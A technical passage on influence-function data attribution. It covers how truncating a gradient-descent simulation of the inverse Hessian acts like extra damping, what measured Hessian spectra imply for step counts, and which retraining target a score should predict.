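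Damping lowers κ because adding λ barely changes the steepest curvature but can make the flattest many times larger. In the table, raising λ from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts κ to 101 and the number of steps required to 233, but also changes the target. Preconditioning, which rescales the gradient to even out the curvatures, lowers κ without changing the target, and it belongs with the methods that solve for the inverse Hessian.

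The learning rate used in training gives a rough check on η. Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, restarted a 150-million-parameter language model from saved checkpoints, on a local quadratic approximation of its loss, with learning rates and batch sizes up to four times larger or smaller. They found that most training uses a learning rate within a factor of two of the one at which it would diverge. For full-batch gradient descent, that threshold is 2/σ_max, so the learning rate used to train a network that way is a fair guess at the largest usable η. But most language models are trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, so their learning rates do not carry over to the simulation's plain gradient steps.

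### Why some scores suffer more than others

The missing fraction applies to a single direction, but a score sums over many, so how much of the score is missing depends on which directions g_b and g_q lie in. 200 steps may be more than enough if both lie in steep directions, but nearly the whole score can be missing if both lie in flat ones.

Take two directions from the table, a steep one with σ = 1 and a flat one with σ = 0.1, and a query whose gradient has component 1 along each. Here are four training examples.

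| Gradient of the example (steep, flat) | Damped influence score | Score after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | −5.94 | −5.93 |
| (3, 0) | −2.97 | −2.96 |
| (0, 1) | −9.09 | −4.40 |
| (−6, 1) | −3.15 | +1.53 |

The example with gradient (0, 1) should rank as more helpful than the one with gradient (6, 0), because its score of −9.09 is more negative. Stopping after 200 steps reverses the order, and the ranking is not correct until step 321. The (0, 1) example still ranks above the one with gradient (3, 0) at 200 steps, but the gap between their scores is 1.43 instead of 6.12. Stopping at 200 steps reverses the order of the (0, 1) example and an example with gradient (x, 0) when x is between about 4.45 and 9.18.

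The error in the last row is worse than a swap because it makes a helpful example look harmful. The example's two contributions have opposite signs and partly cancel, so losing half of one of them reverses the sign of the total. The relative error is 149%, even though neither direction is missing more than 52% of its response.

Truncation doesn't change the ranking when the examples are spread over the eigenvectors in the same proportions. Every score for a given query then shrinks by the same factor, which affects neither the LOO score nor the LDS. Truncation distorts the ranking when some examples act mainly through steep directions and others through flat ones.

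The score can also depend heavily on flat directions even when both gradients lie mostly in high-curvature ones. Suppose g_b and g_q are equal, with 99% of their squared length in a direction with curvature h = 10.01 and 1% in a direction with h = 0.11. Dividing by the curvature gives contributions of 0.0989 and 0.0909, so the flat direction supplies 48% of the score. Stopping after 200 steps misses a quarter of the score.

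### What measured Hessians look like

These rules require the actual curvatures. Researchers usually estimate them with the Lanczos method, which repeatedly multiplies by H, beginning with a starting vector, and uses the products to build a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate those of H. Meterez and colleagues give a rule of thumb that m products resolve eigenvalues down to about 1/m² of the largest.

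Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, were among the first to estimate the density of the Hessian's eigenvalues at scale. Their method gives a slightly blurred version of the density and was meant for networks of more than ten million parameters. Several studies from those years found that the Hessians of trained image classifiers have many eigenvalues near zero and a few large outliers, about as many as there are classes.

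*Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports eight clear outlier eigenvalues for a trained ResNet-50, an image network, from 828.6 down to 20.5. The median of the remaining eigenvalues is 0.0134, about 62,000 times smaller than the largest. This ratio is rough because the top values come from a single run of ten Lanczos iterations on a batch of 128 images.

Meterez and colleagues have made the deepest measurement of the eigenvalue spectrum for language models. They used 1,200 Lanczos iterations, each over 10 million tokens of text, to resolve eigenvalues across six orders of magnitude. The stored vectors for one checkpoint took about 750 gigabytes. In the models trained with small and medium batches, the spectrum has two parts. The first is a head of large eigenvalues, about as many as the 8,192 tokens in the vocabulary, whose eigenvectors lie mostly in the layer that turns internal states into word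 predictions. The second is a long tail in which the i-th eigenvalue falls off as a power of i, with an exponent of about 0.96 for the Gauss-Newton Hessian and 0.65 for the Hessian. The tail has the same shape for every batch size, and the spectra hardly change over the second half of training.

The tail has no gap that would make a sensible stopping point, so there are always more directions with slightly smaller curvature. The simulation has mostly converged along a direction once its damped curvature exceeds about 1/(ηT). If damping is negligible, ten times as many steps therefore reach curvatures ten times smaller. By these exponents, that means about 11 times as many directions of the Gauss-Newton Hessian, or about 35 times as many of the Hessian.

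Negative eigenvalues also occur. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WinQ*, measured the eigenvalues of a one-billion-parameter Llama-3 model while training it to work with weights rounded to a few bits. In its transformer layers, positive and negative eigenvalues carried comparable weight at every precision they tried. With 3-bit weights, the largest eigenvalue in absolute value was 6.2 after 80,000 steps, and 41% of the eigenvalues lay within 0.001 of zero, up from 7% at the start. With 1-bit weights, the figures were 0.9 and 63%. Rounding seems to flatten the loss, so these numbers don't transfer to ordinary models, but the full-precision model had the same mix of signs with larger magnitudes.

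Suppose we run the simulation on the 3-bit model with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, ignoring any trouble from the negative eigenvalues. For the 41% of directions near zero, h is between 0.009 and 0.011. After 200 steps, each of these directions is still missing 80% to 84% of its response, and reducing the error to 1% in all of them takes about 5,100 steps. With λ = 0.01, the simulation would fail if any eigenvalue were below −0.01.

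In the largest model measured so far, with about 120 billion parameters, Granziol and Juarev (2026, *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*) found extremely large negative eigenvalues. This result needs more caution than the others. They ran only ten Lanczos iterations, which by the rule of thumb detect curvatures within a factor of 100 of the largest and miss the flat directions that determine T. They also measured the loss on 64-token sequences of Wikipedia text, because OpenAI has not published the model's training data, and the model may not be near a minimum of that loss. On the much smaller Pythia-160M, using the data it was trained on, they did find isolated outliers, and a sample 30 times larger left the spectrum essentially unchanged.

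### Where the gradients lie

A spectrum gives only the h_i. The error also depends on the products γ_i α_i, and the evidence on these is thinner.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) cites earlier work in which gradients concentrated heavily along the outlier eigenvectors. Those directions converge first, but a short simulation can still miss much of the influence score. The score divides by the curvature, so a small part of the gradient in flat directions can supply half of it, as in the example with 99% of the squared length in a steep direction.

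Meterez and colleagues measured a quantity closer to the one in the formula. They took the gradient of the mean loss at the end of training, squared its component along each eigenvector, and divided by the eigenvalue. This gives the eigenvector's contribution to an undamped influence score in which the same gradient appears on both sides. In the part of the tail they could resolve, the contribution fell off very slowly, with an exponent between 0.1 and 0.2 for the Gauss-Newton Hessian and between 0.3 and 0.6 for the Hessian. If an exponent of 0.15 held over the whole spectrum, the steepest 1% of directions would contribute only 2% of the total.

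That last step is an extrapolation. The measurement also uses curvatures rescaled by Adam, and it concerns the leftover mean gradient, which would be zero at a true minimum, whereas a single example's gradient may be spread quite differently. Damping also weakens the tail, because 1/h stops growing once σ falls below λ. Still, the measurement is the best available hint that flat directions matter for the undamped score.

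### How many steps are enough?

For the ResNet-50, we can calculate how many steps give a 1% error at both the top and median eigenvalues, using the best constant η for each λ.

| Damping λ | Condition number κ | Steps for a 1% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62,000 | 142,000 |
| 0.01 | 35,000 | 82,000 |
| 1 | 819 | 1,885 |
| 10 | 84 | 193 |

A few hundred steps are enough only when the damping λ is around 10. With that much damping, the eight outlier directions keep their curvature, but h is close to 10 in all the other directions, so the method treats those directions nearly alike. Meterez and colleagues resolved curvatures that span a factor of more than a million. Without damping, reaching a 1% error across that range would take over two million steps.

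The step size of 0.03 that worked best for Ma and Nyarko wouldn't work on this network either, because the stability limit at the top eigenvalue is 0.0024. With a step size of 0.03, ηh would be about 25 at that eigenvalue, and each step would multiply the displacement by −24.

For the error to be at most 1% in every direction after T steps, κ must be at most about T/2.3. For T = 200, this limit is 87, so if some directions are completely flat, λ must be at least about 1/86 of the largest curvature. Estimating the largest eigenvalue, which takes a handful of Hessian-vector products, makes it possible to check this before starting.

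Methods that sum the same series directly tend to use far more than 200 terms. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* reports that they usually need hundreds to thousands of Hessian-vector products, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* mentions 5,000 iterations as a setting that people assume is enough for convergence. At η = 0.03 and λ = 0.01, a direction with no curvature would still be missing 22% of its response after 5,000 steps.

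This doesn't settle how much accuracy attribution needs. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) found that better approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores in small networks trained to read 8-by-8-pixel digits. Most of the loss in score quality came from wrong eigenvalues in K-FAC, which EK-FAC corrects. Truncation causes a similar error, since S_T has exactly the same eigenvectors as H_λ⁻¹ but the wrong eigenvalues. But the paper didn't test truncation, and the errors it studied don't necessarily fall on the flat directions, as truncation errors do.

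### Stopping at a random step

Stopping after a fixed number of steps T biases the estimate, and averaging over repeated runs doesn't remove the bias. In *Efficient Optimization of Loops and Limits with Randomized Telescoping Sums*, Beatson and Adams (2019) study a way to remove such a bias on average by stopping at a random step and giving the computed terms extra weight. They trace the method to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who used it to invert matrices, among other things.

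Let Y_n be the score after n steps, with Y_0 = 0, and let Δ_n = Y_n − Y_{n−1} be the change made by step n. From the definition of S_T,

Δ_n = −η g_q⊤ (I − ηH_λ)^{n−1} g_b

and all the Δ_n together add up to the damped influence score. Now draw a stopping step N, with probability P(N), and compute

Ŷ = Σ W(n, N) Δ_n for n from 1 to N

The weights W must compensate for the terms that a short run omits. The estimate is correct on average if each term's average weight is 1, meaning that for every n, the sum of P(N) W(n, N) over all N ≥ n equals 1.

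Beatson and Adams focus on two sets of weights for the terms. "Russian roulette" keeps every term up to N and divides term n by the probability that a run reaches step n. The "single-sample" estimator keeps only the last term, Δ_N, and divides it by P(N). With either estimator, the simulation stores a weighted sum of the step-by-step displacements instead of the final displacement, and the readout works as before.

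In the first table, the direction with σ = 0 has a full response of 100. If a run stops after each step with probability 0.0003, it lasts 3,333 steps on average, and the probability of reaching step n shrinks by a factor of 0.9997 per step, as the terms do. Russian roulette divides each term by this probability, so every weighted term equals 0.03 and the estimate is 0.03N, where N is the number of steps run. The estimate averages 100, but its standard deviation is also 100. A fixed run of 3,333 steps always gives 63, which is biased but usually closer to the full response.

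Shorter runs make this worse, and the variance of the Russian-roulette estimate becomes infinite if the average length falls below roughly 1/(2ηh), which is 1,667 steps here. Random stopping removes the bias but not the dependence on flat directions.

The single-sample estimator does far better in this example. The last term is 0.03 × 0.9997^{N−1} and its probability is 0.0003 × 0.9997^{N−1}, so the estimate, which is their ratio, is exactly 100 for every N. It is exact only because the stopping probabilities match one known curvature. If we add the direction with σ = 1, and both gradients have component 1 along each direction, the total response should be 101. The estimate now has a standard deviation of 7, because very short runs greatly overcount the steep direction and longer runs almost leave it out. A fixed run of length equal to the average N gives 64. A real Hessian has a continuous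 range of small curvatures, and no single set of stopping probabilities matches them all.

The single-sample version was also more robust than Russian roulette in Beatson and Adams's experiments. When they used both to estimate gradients for tuning a learning rate on handwritten digits, the single-sample version converged faster than fixed truncation, while Russian roulette converged very poorly. They also trained a recurrent network with 5.9 million parameters on Wikipedia text. Random truncation helped early on, but their method then fell back to running the full loop and ended up slightly slower.

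Those tasks take thousands of noisy gradient steps, over which the errors can average out. Errors have less chance to average out in attribution. Ma and Nyarko reuse each training example's stored displacement for every query, so an unlucky draw of N distorts that example's scores on all of them. If each example gets its own random N, the errors still tend to cancel in the total for a large group, such as all the articles from one publisher.

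## Does stopping early spoil the estimate, or change the question it answers?

The previous section treated the damped influence score, −g_q⊤ H_λ⁻¹ g_b, as correct and counted any shortfall from stopping at T steps as error. But we choose the damping λ in that score, and a simulation that stops early gives nearly the same response as an exact solution with a larger λ. So whether the shortfall is an error depends on what we want the score to predict, and there are at least four candidates.

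### Truncation acts like extra damping

Along an eigenvector with damped curvature h, the response after T steps is (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h. When ηh is small, (1 − ηh)^T is close to e^(−ηTh), and the response is close to

(1 − e^(−ηTh))/h

The step size and the number of steps now matter only through their product, ηT, which we can call the training time. This response is close to 1/h in steep directions and close to ηT in flat ones. So is 1/(h + 1/(ηT)), which is what the exact inverse gives with an extra 1/(ηT) of damping.

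To see how far apart they can be in between, let x = ηTh and divide the first by the second:

ρ(x) = (1 − e^(−x))(1 + x)/x = 1 + [1 − (1 + x)e^(−x)]/x

For positive x, e^x is greater than 1 + x, so the bracket is positive and ρ is above 1. For the upper limit, differentiate:

ρ′(x) = [(1 + x + x²)e^(−x) − 1]/x²

The product (1 + x + x²)e^(−x) starts at 1, rises until x = 1 and then falls towards zero, so it crosses 1 exactly once. ρ has its only peak at that crossing, where e^x = 1 + x + x². This gives x ≈ 1.793 and ρ = 1 + xe^(−x) ≈ 1.298. The truncated response is therefore never smaller than the damped one and is at most about 30% larger.

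With η = 0.03 and T = 200, the training time is 6 and the implied damping is 1/6, or about 0.17. Here are the four directions from the previous section, which already include an explicit λ of 0.01.

| Damped curvature h | Response after 200 steps | 1/(h + 0.167) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.01 | 0.0999 | 0.0983 | 1.02 |
| 1.01 | 0.988 | 0.850 | 1.16 |
| 0.11 | 4.40 | 3.61 | 1.22 |
| 0.01 | 5.82 | 5.66 | 1.03 |

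The implied damping is about 17 times the explicit damping, so reporting only λ = 0.01 for this simulation leaves out most of the damping.

The four training examples whose ranking went wrong after 200 steps tell the same story. Their truncated scores were −5.93, −2.96, −4.40 and +1.53. Solving exactly with the extra damping gives −5.10, −2.55, −3.61 and +1.49, which puts them in the same order and includes the same sign flip. (A ratio that varies between 1 and 1.30 could still reorder examples whose scores are close, or whose contributions nearly cancel.)

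The match between the truncated and damped responses requires small steps. At T = 1 their ratio is exactly 1 + ηh, which approaches 2 as ηh approaches 1. Their shortfalls also match less closely than the responses themselves. At x = 6 the truncated response is missing 0.25% and the damped one 14%, so truncation does less harm than damping in steep directions.

The match fails completely when the curvature is negative. With h = −0.1 and a training time of 20, the simulated response was 63, while 1/(h + 1/(ηT)) is −20. The simulated response grows too large but keeps its sign.

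Statisticians know a version of this result from linear regression. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2019) compares gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, stopped at time t, with ridge regression, which penalises the squared size of the coefficients. It proves that when the ridge penalty is 1/t, the early-stopped estimate has at most 1.69 times the risk (expected squared error) of the ridge estimate, where 1.69 is the square of the 1.30 above. Vicol and colleagues connected truncation with damping in bilevel optimisation, and Bae and colleagues brought the connection to data attribution. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* applies it to the truncated Neumann series, which is the same operator as S_T.

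### Four things a score could predict

One could want an influence score to predict any of these:

- how far the minimum of the training loss moves when b's weight changes;
- how far it moves if the new model also has to stay close to the trained one;
- how the model would differ if the original training run, with its limited number of steps, had used a different weight on b;
- how the trained model would change if training continued for a while with a different weight on b.

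Each has a simple formula in a direction where the curvature σ and b's gradient stay constant. The table uses a training time of 100 for the original run and 6 for the further training.

| Target | Response per unit of gradient | σ = 1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved minimum | 1/σ | 1.00 | 100 |
| Damped minimum, λ = 0.01 | 1/(σ + λ) | 0.99 | 50 |
| Finite training run | (1 − e^(−100σ))/σ | 1.00 | 63.2 |
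| Further training | (1 − e^(−6σ))/σ | 1.00 | 5.82 |

The choice of question hardly matters in the steep direction, but in the flat direction the answers differ by a factor of 17. A simulation with ηT = 6 and no penalty gives 5.82 there, which matches the answer for further training but is smaller than the other three.

### A damped minimum near the trained model

In a 2022 paper on what influence functions compute, Bae, Ng and colleagues defined a separate quantity for the damped formula to estimate, the proximal Bregman response function.

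Let y_i be the model's output on training example i and y_i* its output at the trained parameters. The Bregman divergence D_i is the loss at y_i minus the tangent to the loss at y_i*. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, it is zero when the output hasn't changed and never negative. For the squared error ½(y − target)², it works out to ½(y_i − y_i*)², and the target value drops out. The response function is the minimum of

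(1/N) Σ D_i(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² + (ε/N) ℓ(θ; b)

The first term penalises changes to the model's outputs on the training data, the second penalises changes to the parameters, and the third changes the weight on b. For removal, ε is −1, so minimisation raises the loss on b as far as the other two terms allow.

At ε = 0 the first two terms are zero at θ*, so θ* exactly minimizes this objective even if training stopped well short of a minimum of the training loss. The matrix of second derivatives at θ* is the Gauss-Newton Hessian G plus λI. Implicit differentiation then gives a response of −(1/N)(G + λI)⁻¹ g_b, which is the damped influence formula with G in place of H. The derivation doesn't require a converged model, a convex training loss or a unique minimum.

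Bae, Ng and colleagues use this function to split the gap between an influence estimate and retraining from scratch into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap comes from starting at θ* instead of at a fresh initialisation.
2. The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty on distance from θ*.
3. The non-convergence gap comes from treating θ* as a minimum when it isn't one.
4. The linearisation error comes from keeping only the first-order effect of ε.
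5. The solver error comes from computing the inverse Hessian's product with a vector inexactly.

The first three account for the difference between retraining and the proximal Bregman response function, and the last two for the difference between that function and the computed estimate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* identifies the warm start and non-convergence as two large contributors. It says that averaging scores over several independently trained models can help with the warm start, and that accounting for finite training can help with non-convergence.

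Truncation can fall under two items in this list, depending on whether we chose λ in advance. If we fixed λ = 0.01, stopping at 200 steps is a solver error, and a large one in flat directions. If we had no particular λ in mind, the same 200 steps solve a problem with λ ≈ 0.18 fairly well, and most of the shortfall counts toward the proximity gap instead. The score is the same under both readings. People often choose λ for numerical convenience, so the second reading is hard to rule out, but it requires reporting λ as about 0.18 rather than 0.01.

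The response function also suggests running the same T simulation steps on the objective above instead of on L with a penalty. This would produce S_T with G in place of H. Neither run would drift when ε = 0, and for a loss convex in the outputs, the starting curvature would never be negative. The method would need the trained model's outputs on each batch, either stored or computed with one extra forward pass.

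### A model trained for a finite time

Bae and colleagues make the strongest case that a truncated response may approximate retraining better than the exact inverse Hessian does, because real training also stops before it converges. In a direction with curvature σ, a run with training time A covers only a fraction 1 − e^(−Aσ) of the distance to the minimum. Retraining without b would also stop short in the flat directions, so removing b has less effect there than the inverse Hessian predicts.

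Their method, SOURCE, estimates b's effect over the whole original run. Each time b appears in a batch, it shifts the parameters a little. Later steps shrink that shift along steep directions and mostly preserve it along flat ones. Tracking every shift exactly requires differentiating back through all the steps, which a later section covers. SOURCE instead divides the run into a few segments and treats each segment as if nothing in it changed.

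Suppose segment ℓ has K_ℓ steps. SOURCE replaces the learning rates in it with their mean η_ℓ, the Hessians with a mean Hessian and b's gradients with a mean gradient. It also treats the random variation at different steps as independent, which ignores the fact that successive parameters are close together. What remains is two functions, or filters, that act on each eigenvalue σ of the mean Hessian:

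- F_r(σ) = (1 − e^(−η_ℓK_ℓσ))/σ turns b's mean gradient into the displacement that builds up during the segment.
- F_S(σ) = e^(−η_ℓK_ℓσ) is the share of an earlier displacement that survives the segment.

b's total effect is the sum of the displacements from each segment, each multiplied by the survival filters of all later segments. With a single segment, only F_r is left, which is the small-step form of S_T. Bae and colleagues derive the implied damping 1/(η_ℓK_ℓ) from this filter and point out that it sets λ, which people otherwise tune by hand.

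With several segments, the method can handle training in stages. If a model trains first on one dataset and then on another, b's effect from the first stage is its first-stage displacement times the second stage's survival filter. An ordinary influence function can't represent this, and can be applied only by pooling the two datasets and assuming that the final parameters are optimal for both.

In practice, SOURCE uses six saved checkpoints grouped into three segments and gets the eigenvalues and eigenvectors from EK-FAC. When training uses momentum β, which carries part of each update over to the next, SOURCE divides the learning rate by 1 − β. It takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function, or three times in a faster version that averages the parameters within each segment.

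### How well finite training predicts retraining

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on regression, image classification, text classification and language modelling, using models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. It had the highest LDS on every task when scores came from a single model, and on every task except CIFAR-10 when they were averaged over ten. The table gives the LDS for one task, a small network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, with half the data removed each time.

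| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |

TracIn adds up dot products between the query's gradient and b's gradient at saved checkpoints. The version of Hydra tested here follows b through training but sets all curvature to zero. Both methods score low, which suggests that very short simulations may also do poorly, because they too come close to a plain dot product of gradients.

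The gap between 0.46 and 0.30 overstates the effect of finite training. Bae and colleagues ran the influence function with a damping of only 10⁻⁸, so the two methods differ in damping as well as in their use of earlier checkpoints. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* gives influence functions the damping that SOURCE implies and solves for the inverse more accurately. With these changes, influence functions computed from a single model reach an LDS of around 0.5 in many settings. The two papers averaged over different numbers of retrained models, so their scores aren't strictly comparable, but much of SOURCE's lead could come from better damping.

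The tests on unfinished training are more informative. Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the targets in FashionMNIST and a dataset about concrete, then trained for only three epochs (passes through the data). Influence functions had beaten TracIn on fully trained models but did worse than it here, and SOURCE still did best. In the two-stage tests, they trained on images from several domains, such as digits rotated by different angles, then on one further domain, and attributed the final model's behaviour to the first-stage data. Across these harder settings, SOURCE on a single model usually beat the other methods averaged over ten models.

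Linear models gave the cleanest comparison. For linear regression the Hessian is the same everywhere, so SOURCE with one segment amounts to a truncated response applied to an average gradient. After three epochs, SOURCE had a higher LDS than the influence function at every proportion of removed data, for both linear and logistic regression. The gap narrowed as training went on. When Bae and colleagues computed the exact minimum instead of training towards it, influence functions predicted the results of retraining very well, even when only one example was removed. The right target therefore depends on how far training got.

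They also removed the training examples that each method ranked as most helpful to a correctly classified test image, retrained the model, and checked whether it then misclassified the image. Removing the examples chosen by SOURCE caused more misclassifications than removing the same number chosen by other methods. SOURCE's advantage was larger when training was unfinished or staged.

### Does this justify T steps from the trained model?

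SOURCE follows the original run, whereas the fixed-step simulation starts at θ* and uses whatever η and T the user chooses. The argument from finite training applies to the simulation only under certain conditions. The most basic is that the simulated training time should be similar to the original run's.

Suppose curvature and gradients stayed constant during the original run, which had training time A. The response of retraining is then (1 − e^(−Aσ))/σ, and the simulation's response is the same formula with ηT in place of A. If ηT is larger than A, the simulation's response lies between those of retraining and the exact inverse, so it is closer to retraining than the inverse is.

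If ηT is smaller, the simulation undershoots and the inverse overshoots. The simulation is closer only when

σ(A − ηT) < ln 2

With A = 100 and ηT = 6, the simulation is closer to retraining than the inverse is only when the curvature is below 0.0074. At σ = 0.01, the inverse gives 100, retraining gives 63.2 and the simulation gives 5.8. Stopping early makes the estimate worse here, even though the original run stopped early too. At σ = 0.001, the simulation is closer than the inverse in absolute terms, but it gives 6, which is still far from the retraining value of 95.

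Actual runs can have a much longer training time than this. The FashionMNIST network in the table trained for 20 epochs on 6,144 images in batches of 64, which makes 1,920 steps. Its learning rate was 0.03 with momentum 0.9, equivalent to 0.3 without momentum, so its training time was 576 and its implied damping was 0.0017. A plain simulation with η = 0.03 would need 19,200 steps to match that, and after 200 steps its implied damping is about 100 times too large. The version with corrupted labels trained for three epochs at a lower learning rate, so its training time was only 28.8, or 960 steps at η = 0.03. Short simulations have the best chance of imitating retraining for models like this one, whose own training stopped early.

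*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* lists implied dampings for two regression tasks, 0.0017 for the concrete data and 0.00091 for a Parkinson's disease dataset. Calculating them from the published settings, with three segments and the usual momentum correction, gives about 0.018 and 0.0091, roughly ten times larger. Whichever pair is right, both values are well below 0.17.

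The same paper also gives direct evidence against stopping too soon. Using digit and FashionMNIST classifiers with λ = 10⁻⁴, the researchers summed the Neumann series for an arbitrary query. At each stage, they kept only the parts of the solution in directions above a chosen curvature, from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁵, and measured the LDS. High-curvature directions converged first, but the LDS kept rising as flatter ones converged. Leaving out the flat directions lowered the LDS substantially.

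This result can be consistent with the case for finite training. Those classifiers also had a training time of 576, so the original run had largely finished training along every direction with curvature well above 0.0017. A simulation with training time 6 finishes only along those with curvature well above 0.17. Retraining therefore responds almost fully in a wide band of directions between these two values, where the short simulation doesn't.

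### What the original run did along the way

Matching the training time is enough only if nothing else changed during training. A varying learning rate causes no trouble by itself. For constant curvature and gradient, the response to any sequence of learning rates η_1, η_2, … is exactly

(1 − (1 − η_1σ)(1 − η_2σ)…)/σ

which, for small steps, depends only on the sum of the learning rates. A high rate followed by a low one gives almost the same result as a constant rate with the same sum.

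The schedule matters when b's gradient changes, as it usually does. An example often has a large gradient early in training and a small one once the model fits it. The simulation uses only the gradient at the end.

Suppose a run has two halves, each with training time 50, and a direction has σ = 0.01. Example b's mean gradient is 1 in the first half and 0.1 in the second, and is still 0.1 at the end. The first half produces a displacement of 39.3, of which 61%, or 23.9, remains after the second half. The second half adds 3.9, so the total is 27.8. A simulation from θ* with a matching training time of 100 gives 6.3, and the exact inverse gives 10. Both are far below 27.8, though the inverse is closer.

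With σ = 1, almost nothing from the first half survives, and all three answers are 0.1. The history matters only in directions flat enough to retain it, which are also the directions where truncation matters. So the original run's failure to converge in flat directions doesn't by itself justify stopping the simulation before it converges there. SOURCE handles the changing gradients by saving checkpoints from early in training, which a method that only has θ* can't recover.

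The optimiser also affects the damping. Adam multiplies the gradient by a matrix P before each step, and Bae and colleagues show that finite training then acts like adding P⁻¹/(ηK) to the Hessian, where K is the number of steps. This damps some parameters far more than others. Plain simulated steps damp every direction equally, so no choice of T makes them match an Adam run. Using the same P in the simulated steps would help if P was saved and didn't change much during training.

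SOURCE can be less accurate when gradients and curvature change quickly within a segment, which Bae and colleagues warn can happen when large transformers, the networks behind language models, train from scratch. More segments would help but require more computation. SOURCE also needs the learning rates and checkpoints from the original run, which are unavailable for many published models.

### Further training as the target

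Someone who has only the final model can instead ask how it would respond to a little more training with b's weight changed. Answering this question requires no record of the original run. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose further training as the standard for this situation. They adjust for the effect of the extra training itself and average over its randomness.

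If further training means T full-batch gradient steps of size η on the loss L ± (ε/N)ℓ(b), the simulation performs exactly those steps, so stopping after T steps introduces no error. The penalty on distance from θ* is then unnecessary and would change the answer. The comparison also avoids the objection to Koh and Liang's early test, because both runs are equally long and the effect of training longer cancels to first order.

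Wei and colleagues argue that gradient-based attribution methods all approximate further training, each in a different way. In their experiments, methods based on plain gradients sometimes approximated it well, but became less accurate as the further training got longer. Influence functions were more stable but, to the researchers' surprise, less accurate. The formula for S_T explains why plain gradients became less accurate, because the response is nearly the same in every direction only at short training times.

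The drawback of this target is that it depends on T. Scores from 20 steps and from 2,000 steps measure different things, so neither is a more accurate version of the other. A publisher owed money for its text, or an engineer looking for the cause of a bad output, also usually wants to know what would have happened without the data, not what happens over the next 200 steps. Further training measures how sensitive the finished model is to b, and it can miss examples that had a large effect early in training but that the model now fits well.

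### When the targets agree

For very long training runs, some of these distinctions disappear. Mlodozeniec and colleagues followed b's response through stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random batch at each step. They proved that, if the parameters converge to a set of local minima, the response converges to

H⁺ g_b + a part in directions where the curvature is zero

for down-weighting b, so up-weighting reverses the sign. Here H⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, which divides by σ where σ isn't zero and gives zero where it is. Influence functions with a pseudo-inverse therefore describe the end of a long run without any assumption that the loss is convex.

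The theorem needs several other assumptions:

- The Hessian and b's gradient vary smoothly and stay bounded, and so do the parameters and the response during training.
- The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.
- At the minima, b's gradient has no component in directions of zero curvature.
- The nonzero curvatures at the minima all stay above some positive number.
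- Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, started near the minima, converges to them fast enough.

The assumption about b's gradient keeps the response from growing without bound. In a direction with σ = 0, S_T without damping is ηT times the gradient's component in that direction, which grows with T unless the component is zero. If it is zero in every such direction, S_T has the same limit, H⁺ g_b, provided the step size is stable and there is no negative curvature. Explicit damping isn't needed to reach this limit and would move the answer away from it.

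The zero-curvature part of the response depends on the path of training. A displacement from early in the run may lie in a direction that later becomes flat, where further steps never remove it. The simulation can't reproduce this part because it starts at θ* with no displacement. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression, this part is zero throughout training, so the response converges exactly to the influence formula.

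They checked the theorem on a small network trained on the concrete data. Late in training, the changes predicted by the followed response correlated at about 90% with those predicted by influence functions, and more strongly at smaller learning rates. The gradient of the measured output had only a tiny component in the zero-curvature directions, so the history-dependent part hardly affected the predictions on this task.

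The assumption about learning rates is demanding because it requires infinite training time even though the rates must shrink. If the rate at step k is 1/k, a thousand steps give a training time of only 7.5, and a million give 14.4. A constant learning rate accumulates training time much faster but violates the condition on the squares.

Even with a positive lower limit on curvature, training can take a long time to converge. A direction with curvature σ needs a training time of 4.6/σ to get within 1% of its final response. Meterez and colleagues measured a long tail of small curvatures in language models, so a run of any realistic length leaves many directions unconverged. In those directions, the shift in the minimum and the change in the finite run's result remain different targets for an estimate.

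## When does the simulation depart from the linear theory?

The formula for S_T holds to first order when the trained model is at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, and the simulation uses plain full-batch gradient descent. The added weight must also be small enough for its first-order effect to dominate, and S_T approaches a limit as T grows only if the damped curvatures are positive. Large networks rarely meet all of these conditions, and each failure causes a different kind of error.

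### A model that hasn't converged

If training stopped with a leftover gradient r at θ*, both weighted runs drift downhill, and the two-run score cancels the drift itself. But the drift also changes the gradients and curvatures along the way. With φ(x) again standing for the output after a run with added weight x = ε/N, the score as x shrinks is

φ′(0) = −g_q(θ_T)⊤ η Σ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) g_b(θ_t) for t from 0 to T − 1

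where θ_t is the unweighted run after t steps and H_t is the damped Hessian there. Besides the product of different matrices noted earlier, the gradient of b now comes from each point along the path, and the query gradient from the end of it.

In a one-parameter example, the loss has slope 0.08 and curvature 0.5 at θ*, and the curvature rises by 1 for each unit of θ. In both runs, θ falls by 0.2 to the true minimum, where the curvature is 0.3. If g_b is 1 throughout and there is no damping, a long simulation gives a response of 3.33, while the inverse Hessian at θ* gives 2. The drift has cancelled, but the simulated response is still two-thirds larger than the influence score at θ* because it is the response at the nearby minimum.

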